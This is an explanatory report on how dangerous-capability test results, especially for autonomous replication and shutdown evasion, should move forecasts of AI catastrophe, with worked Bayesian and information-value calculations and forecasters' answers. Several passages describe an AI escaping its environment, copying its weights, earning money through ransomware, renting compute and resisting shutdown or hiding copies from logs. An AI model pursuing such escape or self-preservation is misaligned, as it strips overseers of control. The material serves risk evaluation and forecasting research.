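# How much early dangerous-capability test results should move forecasts of AI catastrophe

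## What the tests look for and what the forecasts predict

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or copying itself onto new machines without human help. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups run these tests, often before a new model's release. A forecast of AI catastrophe estimates the probability that AI will kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, by some date that may be decades away. Forecasting researchers collect these estimates from AI experts and from people with good forecasting records.

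If dangerous-capability tests give early warning, as evaluators intend, an alarming result should raise forecasts of AI catastrophe, and a run of reassuring results should lower them. The size of the change is much harder to estimate, because a test shows only what one system could do on one set of tasks when it was tested. Whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 also depends on systems nobody has built yet and on what people let those systems do.

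### Replication, resources and shutdown

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers need two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations measure its propensity to use its abilities harmfully. The paper defines "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and lists nine abilities that might contribute to it, from cyberattack to political strategy.

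One of the nine, self-proliferation, requires several abilities used in sequence. The model escapes the computing environment where its developer runs it, perhaps by exploiting a software flaw or getting an engineer to help. It takes a copy of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. It then earns money, for example through freelance online work or ransomware, and spends it on cloud computing to run many more AI systems.

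Later authors mostly call this autonomous replication. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) divides it into exfiltration, in which the model copies its weights to an outside server, and adaptation, in which it gets itself working in the new environment. Resource acquisition, in the middle of the chain, means earning money and renting hardware. This step matters because the copied weights can't run without hardware.

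Shutdown evasion means continuing to run when people try to switch the system off. It is hard to classify as either an ability or a tendency. Shevlane and colleagues list resisting shutdown among the propensities, but one developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats it as part of an "ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources", and counts the ability "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". Under that wording, a model that would copy itself only on a user's orders has the ability, while a model that always tries to resist shutdown but always fails does not.

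In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues combined the three abilities in one question, which they put to 22 forecasters in 2023. The replication question is whether METR or a similar body will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research, formerly ARC Evals) is an independent organization that tests leading models. Because the answer depends on what evaluators conclude, it depends partly on how hard they look.

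METR is one of many groups that test for dangerous capabilities. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining such tests into one profile, cites METR's trials of AI agents on realistic autonomous tasks, self-proliferation tests by Phuong and colleagues, and the "system cards" in which developers report their own findings. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured models on steps towards replication, such as obtaining computing power. Most leading developers now test new models for at least some of the relevant abilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They also rely increasingly on outside testers, who often get little time and limited access to the model, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A finding of "no dangerous ability" from a rushed test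 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Even a solid positive finding is evidence about only some of the conditions for a catastrophe. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, humans lose control of an AI system only if the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them against human control, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A customer service chatbot with no access to cloud computing, for example, lacks opportunities that an agent managing servers has. Whether a system can replicate itself is almost entirely a question of capability, and replication is only one of the capabilities involved.

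Researchers concentrate on capabilities partly because they have more evidence about them than about propensities. Uuk and colleagues did so because the literature on propensities is still sparse, and they add that the two are sometimes hard to separate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the science of measuring either is not fully mature. For release decisions, Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment (a mismatch between what the system pursues and what its developers intend). This is a sensible rule for caution, but forecasters can't use it because they have to estimate how likely that misuse or misalignment is.

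### What counts as a catastrophe

People use "AI catastrophe" for events of wildly different sizes, and much of the apparent disagreement between published numbers comes from this.

Extinction is the narrowest outcome. The organizers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counted AI as causing extinction if it reduced the world's population below 5,000. Existential catastrophe is somewhat broader. Rosenberg and colleagues defined it as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that world economic output stays below $1 trillion a year, or population below one million, for at least a million years. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the phrase even more broadly, for any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but left a few hundred million people alive in a working economy, that could count as an existential catastrophe under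 Ord's definition but not under Rosenberg and colleagues' definition.

Forecasters usually use "global catastrophe" for a less severe outcome than these, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Today that would mean over 800 million deaths. Humanity would be able to recover from most such catastrophes.

Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 areas of AI risk to carry at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years, where either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to qualify. The effect of the threshold is clearest when the same group answers both kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of experts from May and June 2026. Their median forecasts for 2050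 were a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by then, and a 2% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe.

### The spread of forecasts

The usual starting point is the 2022 tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They argued in teams from June to October. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the discussion did not materially move either group, even with money on offer for persuasive arguments.

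The institute now also runs a standing panel, LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophe. In September 2026 the institute added forecasts by AI models, taking the median of four leading ones. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports both sets of forecasts.

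| Forecasters (medians) | Outcome from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction (under 5,000 people left) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction (under 5,000 people left) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
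| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | At least 10% of people die | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The fall from 12% to 5% between 2022 and 2026 probably doesn't show that experts became less worried, because different people answered. Only 30 AI experts gave the 2022 catastrophe figures. Among the tournament's experts in all fields, about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage of the tournament report quoted in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Worry about AI is common in that movement.

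No one yet knows which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 short-range tournament questions that had been resolved by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had essentially no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

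Some critics would discard the forecasts altogether. Forecasters normally start from a reference class, a set of similar past events they can count. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction by AI has no such class, because neither animal extinctions nor the industrial revolution can show whether people will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, partly agrees. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the true figures could be higher or lower. So nobody should treat 2% as a measurement, but someone who distrusts it can still ask in which direction, and roughly how far, a new finding should move it.

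### From a finding to a new forecast

Let *U* be the ultimate question, the distant outcome being forecast, such as whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Let *C* be an indicator question, one that resolves sooner and whose answer may change the forecast of *U*, such as the replication question. A conditional forecast is the probability of *U* given a yes to *C*, or given a no.

Forecasters already make forecasts conditional on AI progress in general. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. A single test result is much smaller news than either scenario. The AI models' forecasts cover a more modest change. Each model assumed that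 the top score on a broad index of AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own expectations. Under that assumption, their forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

Bayes's rule gives the size of the change that a finding justifies. It is simplest with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\frac{P(U \mid C)}{P(\text{not } U \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid U)}{P(C \mid \text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)}$$

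The left-hand side is the odds of *U* after the finding, and the last fraction is the odds before it. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if *U* will happen than if it will not. If the ratio is 1, even an alarming finding leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 2 changes the odds to 2 to 19, or a probability of about 9.5%. In terms of 1,000 possible futures, 50 end in catastrophe. If evaluators report dangerous replication ability in 40% of those 50 futures and in 20% of the other 950, then 20 catastrophic futures and 190 safe ones have a positive report. Catastrophe therefore occurs in 20 of the 210 futures with a positive report, or 9.5%, and in 30 of the 790 without one, or 3.8%. With these numbers, a positive report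 raises the forecast by 4.5 percentage points, while the absence of one lowers it by only 1.2.

How far a forecast moves also depends on where it starts. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a forecast of 25% to 40%, and a forecast of 0.1% to 0.2%. Two people who update this way agree exactly about the strength of the evidence, but comparing only their shifts in percentage points, 15 and 0.1, would hide that agreement.

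The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the likelihood ratio implied by a person's forecasts with and without a given condition. After the 2022 tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, AI cheap and able enough to substitute fully for human labor, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of about 4.5 and 3, though both are rough because the follow-up question concerned human extinction without specifying AI as the cause. Still, the superforecasters, who were the more skeptical group, treated the arrival of such AI as slightly stronger evidence than the experts did.

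A likelihood ratio also depends on how people respond to the test result. Some LEAP panelists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a clear demonstration of replication would both reveal danger and help reduce it, so the ratio would be lower than if no one responded.

How much should a positive answer to the replication question move a forecast of catastrophe by 2100? Why do forecasters say it would move theirs so little, and are they right? Which results, from this test or any other, would matter most?

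## How to measure what an answer is worth to a forecast

Bayes's rule gives the change that a known finding justifies. Before evaluators report, though, nobody knows what they will find, and a forecaster choosing which questions to follow has to allow for both answers. A yes might transform the forecast but hardly ever happen, while a no might be almost certain and barely matter. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to rank more than 30 indicator questions, on subjects from self-replicating AI to war between major powers, so they needed one number per question that took account of both answers. They used information value, which is the expected change in a forecast from learning the answer to *C*, measured on a log scale. (Their own name for it is "value of information", or VOI.)

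### The forecast after a no

The calculation starts from three numbers: the current forecast *P(U)*, the probability *P(C)* of a yes, and the forecast *P(U|C)* that the person would make after a yes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data and code behind the 2023 study, records exactly these three for each participant and question. The researchers worked out the forecast after a no themselves. They could do this because today's forecast has to equal the average of the two possible later forecasts, with each weighted by its probability:

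$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Rearranging gives the missing number:

$$P(U \mid \text{not } C) = \frac{P(U) - P(C)\,P(U \mid C)}{1 - P(C)}$$

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The forecaster sees a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 (a "yes"), and would raise the catastrophe forecast to 28% if it did. In 1,000 possible futures, 200 end in catastrophe and the answer is yes in 350. Of those 350, 98 (28%) end in catastrophe. The other 102 catastrophes fall among the 650 futures where the answer is no, so the forecast after a no is 102 in 650, or 15.7%.

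If *P(U|C)* equals *P(U)*, a no also leaves the forecast unchanged. One participant, under the alias Eve, put the probability of catastrophe at 3% and kept it at 3% when supposing that AI came to play a large part in major cyberattacks. Either answer to the cyberattack question would leave Eve's forecast at 3%, so the question has an information value of zero.

### From log scores to information value

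The log score grades a forecast by taking the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave that outcome 100% scores 0. Anyone who gave it less gets a negative score, and the lower the probability, the lower the score.

Suppose the answer is yes and the forecaster moves from 20% to 28%. If catastrophe follows, the new forecast scores −0.553 in base-10 logs instead of −0.699, a gain of 0.146. If no catastrophe follows, the new forecast scores 0.046 lower than the old one would have, because the forecaster gave safety a 72% chance instead of 80%. Weighted by the forecaster's new probabilities of 28% and 72%, the gain is 0.04092 and the loss is 0.03295, so the expected improvement is 0.00797.

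This expected improvement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new forecast from the old one. Statisticians use it generally to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no outcome it has two terms:

$$D_{\text{yes}} = P(U \mid C)\log\frac{P(U \mid C)}{P(U)} + P(\text{not } U \mid C)\log\frac{P(\text{not } U \mid C)}{P(\text{not } U)}$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the forecast hasn't changed. The same formula with "not *C*" in place of *C* gives the divergence after a no, which in the example is 0.00267. Information value is the average of the two:

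$$\text{Information value} = P(C)\,D_{\text{yes}} + P(\text{not } C)\,D_{\text{no}}$$

For the example, that is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045. The institute's published values all use base-10 logs. Dividing by 0.301 converts them to bits, which use base 2. The example then comes to 0.015 bits, compared with one bit for learning the result of a fair coin toss.

The formula is older than the forecasting studies. Since *P(C)* times *P(U|C)* is just the probability that *C* and *U* both happen, the whole expression can be rewritten as a sum over the four possible combinations of answers:

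$$\sum_{c,\,u} P(c, u)\log\frac{P(c, u)}{P(c)\,P(u)}$$

Information theorists know this sum as the mutual information of *C* and *U*. It compares how often each combination should occur with how often it would occur if the two questions had nothing to do with each other. Here are the 1,000 futures of the example again, with the numbers for unrelated questions in parentheses:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
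|---|---|---|
| Yes to *C* | 98 (70) | 252 (280) |
| No to *C* | 102 (130) | 548 (520) |

The information value is small because the two sets of numbers are not very different. Swapping *C* and *U* also doesn't change the sum, so we would learn exactly as much about catastrophe from the answer about replication as we would about replication from the answer about catastrophe.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this quantity in 1956 to measure how much people learn from an experiment, building on Claude Shannon's theory of information. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) calls it "Lindley's measure" and reports that statisticians use it widely, for instance to design experiments. Lindley meant it for experiments meant to gain knowledge, not to reach a decision. A question can therefore have a high information value and still be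 useless to someone who would make the same choice whatever the answer.

### Share of maximum

On its own, 0.0045 means little to anyone. Rosenberg and colleagues put it in proportion by asking what a perfect question would be worth, one whose answer settled *U* completely. After a yes from such an oracle the forecast would be 100%, and after a no it would be 0%. The information value then reduces to

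$$P(U)\log\frac{1}{P(U)} + P(\text{not } U)\log\frac{1}{P(\text{not } U)}$$

which is the entropy of *U*, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For a forecast of 20% it is 0.217. Dividing 0.0045 by 0.217 gives 2.1%, the question's share of maximum (the studies' "POM VOI", for "percent of max").

Values on this scale are generally low, even for a question that could move a forecast from 20% to 28%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe another imaginary forecaster, at 25%, who would drop to about 6% if a certain event happened and rise to about 30% if it didn't, and who gives the event a one-in-five chance. Most people would say that whether the event happens is an important question. Its share of maximum is only about 5%, because after either answer the forecaster still doesn't know whether the catastrophe will happen.

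The maximum depends heavily on the starting forecast. Someone who starts at 0.1% expects the oracle to say no 999 times in 1,000, and each no improves the log score by only 0.0004. The one yes improves it by 3. The expected gain is therefore about 0.0034, and no question can be worth more than that to this person. For someone who starts at 25%, the maximum is 0.24, about 70 times as large.

As a result, two people can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still get very different information values from it. In the earlier replication example, with positive reports in 40% of catastrophic futures and 20% of safe ones, the question is worth 0.0082 to a forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and 0.000045 to one who puts it at 0.1%. The first value is about 180 times the second. Dividing each value by its maximum gives 3.3% and 1.3%, which removes most of the gap.

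*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same institute, concluded that the share captures how informative a question is better than the raw value does. It describes the share as the fraction of the uncertainty about *U* that a question resolves in expectation, since a single answer can increase uncertainty. In the example, a yes moves the forecast from 20% to 28%, which is closer to even odds, so the entropy rises from 0.217 to 0.258 even though the forecaster has learned something. The average entropy over both answers still falls, to 0.2128, and that fall of 0.0045 is the information value again. A technical note by McCaslin and colleagues treats the divergence after a yes as a fall in entropy, which this example contradicts. For a related reason, Roche and Shogenji argue in *Information and Inaccuracy* that mutual information should be read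 as a reduction in expected inaccuracy rather than in uncertainty, since more information is supposed to leave people better placed. Their reading fits the log-score derivation, where each answer brings an expected gain even if it leaves the forecaster less sure.

### The choice of a log scale

Rosenberg and colleagues used logs rather than percentage points to measure changes in probability because many of their forecasters were moving between very small probabilities, and they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The first doubles the risk, while the second raises it by a fifth.

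Logs alone don't actually produce that order. Take two questions, each with a 20% chance of a yes. One would raise a forecast of 0.1% to 0.2%, and the other would raise a forecast of 15% to 18%:

| Measure | From 0.1% to 0.2% | From 15% to 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change in percentage points | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| Expected squared change | 0.00000025 | 0.000225 |
| Information value (base-10 logs) | 0.000046 | 0.00037 |
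| Share of maximum | 1.3% | 0.2% |

The second question looks 30 times as important as the first in percentage points, 900 times in squared changes, and 8 times on the log measure. Only the share of maximum ranks the first question, the doubling, higher. Dividing the squared changes by their own maximum would still leave the second question ahead by about 7 to 1. So a reader who shares the researchers' intuition about small probabilities should look at their shares of maximum and be wary of comparing raw values between forecasters.

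Plain percentage points also face a more technical objection. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in at least one decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions: news never carries a negative amount of information, news that changes no beliefs carries none, and the order in which someone reads several pieces of news does not change the total on average.

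Plain distance fails the last condition. Suppose a forecaster at 50% will receive both a hint, which moves the forecast to 25% or 75%, and the full answer. If the full answer comes first, the forecast moves 50 points and the hint then adds nothing. If the hint comes first, the forecast moves 25 points and then, on average, another 37.5. The forecaster ends up knowing the same thing either way, but the total movement is 50 points in the first case and 62.5 in the second.

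Squared distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence both pass. Squared distance goes with the Brier score, the commonest way of grading forecasters, and with variance as the measure of uncertainty, just as the divergence goes with the log score and entropy. Choosing between them is a judgment about which errors matter, and it can change the ranking of questions even for one person. Consider a forecaster at 10% with two questions available:

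- The first has an even chance of moving the forecast to 20% or to 0%.
- The second has a 5% chance of moving it to 60% and otherwise lowers it to 7.4%.

The second question is worth more under squared error (0.013 to 0.010), but the first is worth more under the log measure (0.033 to 0.018). A fall from 10% to 0% counts the same as a rise from 10% to 20% under squared error, but more than twice as much under the log measure, because the forecaster can now rule the catastrophe out. The log measure therefore gives more credit to a dangerous-capability test with a highly trustworthy all-clear, if anyone can build one.

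### Value of discrimination

Information value concerns one person's forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues also wanted to know which answers would bring together two groups of forecasters, one near 0.1% and the other near 25%. They measured this with value of discrimination (VOD), the amount by which the answer to *C* is expected to shrink the disagreement between two forecasters.

They define disagreement with the same divergence. If Alice's forecast is *a* and Bob's is *b*, it is what Alice would gain in log score by adopting Bob's forecast if Bob is right, plus what Bob would gain by adopting Alice's if Alice is right. The sum of the two divergences simplifies neatly:

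$$J(a, b) = (a - b)\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}\right)$$

In words, disagreement is the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds. Value of discrimination is today's disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known:

$$\text{VOD} = J_{\text{now}} - \left[\,w\,J_{\text{yes}} + (1 - w)\,J_{\text{no}}\,\right]$$

The weight *w* is a probability for *C*, but Alice and Bob may disagree on that too. The researchers take the geometric mean of their odds by multiplying Alice's odds on *C* by Bob's and taking the square root. They use odds because the combined probabilities of yes and no then add up to one, whereas geometric means of the probabilities generally don't.

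A positive value marks a convergent question, where the pair should disagree less after the answer, and a negative value marks a divergent one. To show the method, the study's appendix has Alice and Bob disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI):

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AGI | 99% | 1% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 60% | 1% |
| Probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
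| Probability of catastrophe if it does not | 60% | 0.4% |

Their disagreement starts at about 1.28. If AGI arrives, they both say 60% and the disagreement vanishes. If it doesn't, Bob becomes even less worried and the disagreement grows to about 1.53. Alice's odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the compromise is even odds, and the expected disagreement is half of 1.53. The value of discrimination is about 0.52. As with information value, the researchers also divide this by the most that a question could achieve, which here is the initial disagreement, and get 40%.

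That 40% is a share of the gap on the log scale, as are all the published shares. In percentage points, the question would close about half the gap, since Alice and Bob start 59 points apart and would on average end about 30 points apart. In other cases, the share in percentage points can be smaller than the share on the log scale.

The even weighting also assumes a 50% chance of AGI, which neither Alice nor Bob believes. By Alice's odds, the disagreement is almost sure to disappear, while by Bob's it is almost sure to grow, with an expected increase of about 0.23. So this supposedly convergent question would look divergent to Bob. That doesn't make the even weighting wrong, since an outsider with no view on AGI has to use some weight, but "in expectation" here refers to the expectation of a third party who takes the midpoint of Alice's and Bob's probabilities.

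A question can have a high value of discrimination even if it has no information value for one of the pair. Alice would say 60% with or without AGI, so she expects to learn nothing from the answer, while for Bob it is worth about 40% of the maximum. The best convergent questions account for nearly all of a disagreement. In another of the study's examples, one person puts extinction from AI at 1% and the other at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and well under 1% if it doesn't. Their real disagreement is about whether that growth will happen, so the answer would remove over 99% of their measured disagreement.

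A question becomes divergent when people interpret the same answer differently. Suppose two forecasters both put catastrophe at 10% and both see a 25% chance that evaluators will report dangerous replication ability. The first would raise their forecast to 19% after such a report, taking it as a sign that danger is close. The second would lower theirs to 4%, taking it as a sign that testers catch problems in time. To be coherent, the first must drop to 7% if the evaluators don't report this ability, and the second must rise to 12%. The two start in agreement but will disagree whatever the evaluators report, so the value of discrimination is negative, at about −0.04.

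### Red flags and green flags

Information value multiplies each change in the forecast by its probability, so it can be very low for an improbable event that would raise the forecast sharply. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore separately list "red flags", the events that would raise a forecast most if they happened, however improbable. "Green flags" are the events that would lower it most.

One red flag for the skeptical group was a pair of AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second about ten times worse than the first. The median skeptic gave this a 0.25% chance and would have raised the forecast of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if it happened. For someone who held exactly those views, the question's information value would be about 0.000023, less than 1% of the maximum. A question with an even chance of moving the same person's forecast to 0.13% or 0.07% would be worth nearly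 as much, 0.000020, even though it could never change the forecast by more than a third and the first question has a small chance of raising it thirteenfold.

The low value of a red flag also depends entirely on the forecaster's own estimate that the event won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues replaced that estimate with the other side's and kept the forecaster's conditional forecasts the same. The result measures how much one group expects the other to learn. The median member of the concerned group gave the two disasters a 5% chance, and at that probability the same question would be worth about 20 times as much to the skeptic. The researchers suggest that where the two figures differ widely, the groups could bet on how surprised one of them will be.

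## What 22 forecasters said a positive finding would do to their forecasts

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues had two groups of forecasters who disagreed about AI risk work together to find out why. In this kind of study, called an adversarial collaboration, the two sides try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. All 22 participants spent about an hour on the replication question and said how a yes would affect their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, is the peer-reviewed account of the project.

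### Two groups chosen for their disagreement

The skeptical group was made up of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All 11 had taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, the researchers started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who could present the case for worry clearly. They expected everyone in this group to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, but two people gave lower estimates, of 9% and 4%.

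The project paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics worked longer partly because they read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on what advanced AI might do, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and then proposed indicator questions. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 question ideas, of which 33 became ten-minute forecasts and four became hour-long ones.

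The discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. The skeptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments. They said that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected, GPT-4 having just come out.

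Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. In a survey at the end, members of each group could list the other side's best arguments much as the other side put them. It also isn't unusual for people to finish an adversarial collaboration with their views unchanged. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had been through one, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together, but the 22 forecasters had only arguments to go on because the events they were debating were years away.

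### What would count as a yes

The rules of the replication question set a deadline of December 31, 2030, and spell out what evaluators must find that state-of-the-art AI models can do:

- devise effective strategies for autonomous replication, meaning detailed plans that would let them copy themselves without direct human help
- acquire resources effectively, by independently getting whatever they need to run and replicate
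- evade deactivation "in the wild", meaning that they can resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment

Evaluators have to demonstrate these abilities in real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate them, but they set their own standard for what is "effective". If several evaluators disagree, a panel of experts works out what most of them believe.

These rules make some parts of the question much easier to satisfy than others. A workable plan is enough for replication, even if no model has copied itself. Evading deactivation could be far harder. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study argued that, under one reading of this condition, a model built to run on specialized hardware would have to do work that would take a team of human engineers. One of the concerned participants, under the alias Zoe, similarly argued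 that because cloud servers keep logs, a model would have to hide some of its copies from people already looking for them or hack into other machines.

Several skeptics worried that evaluators might report a positive finding too readily. Ash could imagine them finding that a model met the conditions "in an underwhelming way", and Eve thought that safety organizations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had technically met them. A negative answer could mean either that models lack the abilities or that nobody ran a suitable test. Ume, from the concerned group, doubted that anyone would think it wise to test a powerful system in a sufficiently open environment.

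### The answers

These are the medians that Rosenberg and colleagues report for the hour-long version of the question:

| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes | 1% | 25% |
| Catastrophe forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Catastrophe forecast after a yes | 1% | 25% |
| Catastrophe forecast after a no | 0.10% | 22.78% |
| Information value | 0.00000076 | 0.0032 |
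| Share of maximum | 0.90% | 1.35% |

For the typical participant, learning the answer in 2030 would therefore be about 1% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The two groups look surprisingly similar on this measure, even though their forecasts of catastrophe differ by a factor of 250.

Each of the other rows gives the median of a separate list of answers, so a column can't be read as one person's forecasts. In the concerned column, the median is 25% today, stays at 25% after a yes and falls to 22.78% after a no. No coherent person could hold all three forecasts, because today's has to be an average of the two later ones. The medians can combine this way because the person in the middle of one list may not be in the middle of the next. Suppose three forecasters start at 60%, 25% and 10%, and would move to 3%, 35% and 25% after a yes. The median stays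 at 25%, although two of the three have become more worried and the third has dropped from 60% to 3%.

In an appendix, Rosenberg and colleagues give the median change instead. For the concerned group, it is a rise from 22.9% to 30.5%, which matches the answers of one participant, Yael. For the skeptics, it is a rise from 0.1% to 0.25%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of about 1.5 and 2.5. The skeptics' medians in the table, 0.1% now and 1% after a yes, would imply a ratio of about 10, which greatly overstates how much a positive finding would move them. Two of the skeptics started at 1.5% and 3%, so they could have answered "1% or more" even if the finding would not change their forecasts.

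The same problem affects the information values. A skeptic with exactly the group's median views would see a 1% chance of a yes, and a yes would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. Their information value would be about 0.000063, roughly 80 times the group's actual median information value.

Individual answers are more informative than any of these medians, so the table below shows six. The forecasts after a "no" and the likelihood ratios are calculated from the participants' other numbers.

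| Participant | Group | Forecast now | Chance of a yes | After a yes | After a no | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Skeptical | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.015% | 260 |
| Gus | Skeptical | 0.5% | 3.5% | 5% | 0.34% | 10 |
| Blake | Skeptical | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 1.1 |
| Yael | Concerned | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 1.5 |
| No alias given | Concerned | 25% | 40% | 17% | 30% | 0.6 |
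| Ume | Concerned | 60% | 6% | 3% | 64% | 0.02 |

Kim and Gus were the only skeptics who expected a major change. In the concerned group, five people, including Yael, would have raised their forecasts by 5 to 20 percentage points, and the last two in the table would have lowered theirs. The remaining 13 participants expected much smaller changes, and two of the skeptics expected none.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the skeptics were typically unpersuaded by theoretical arguments for AI risk but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. This describes Kim and Gus very well but the rest of the group less closely, since the median skeptic's forecast would still have been only 0.25% after a demonstration.

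### Why the same report would alarm some people and reassure others

Kim thought a real positive finding would multiply the risk by about 100. "An AGI virus is an incredibly scary thing," Kim wrote, imagining a system that spread undetected while it pursued a hidden goal. Kim thought one mistake or one malicious person might be enough to release it, even if most advanced AI were safe. But a lot would depend, Kim added, on whether the result was real or a model had merely passed some researchers' toy threshold. Gus reasoned that a positive finding would mean people were building systems that were hard to control and on their way to acting independently. That would raise the risk even if the systems weren't misaligned or exceptionally capable in other ways.

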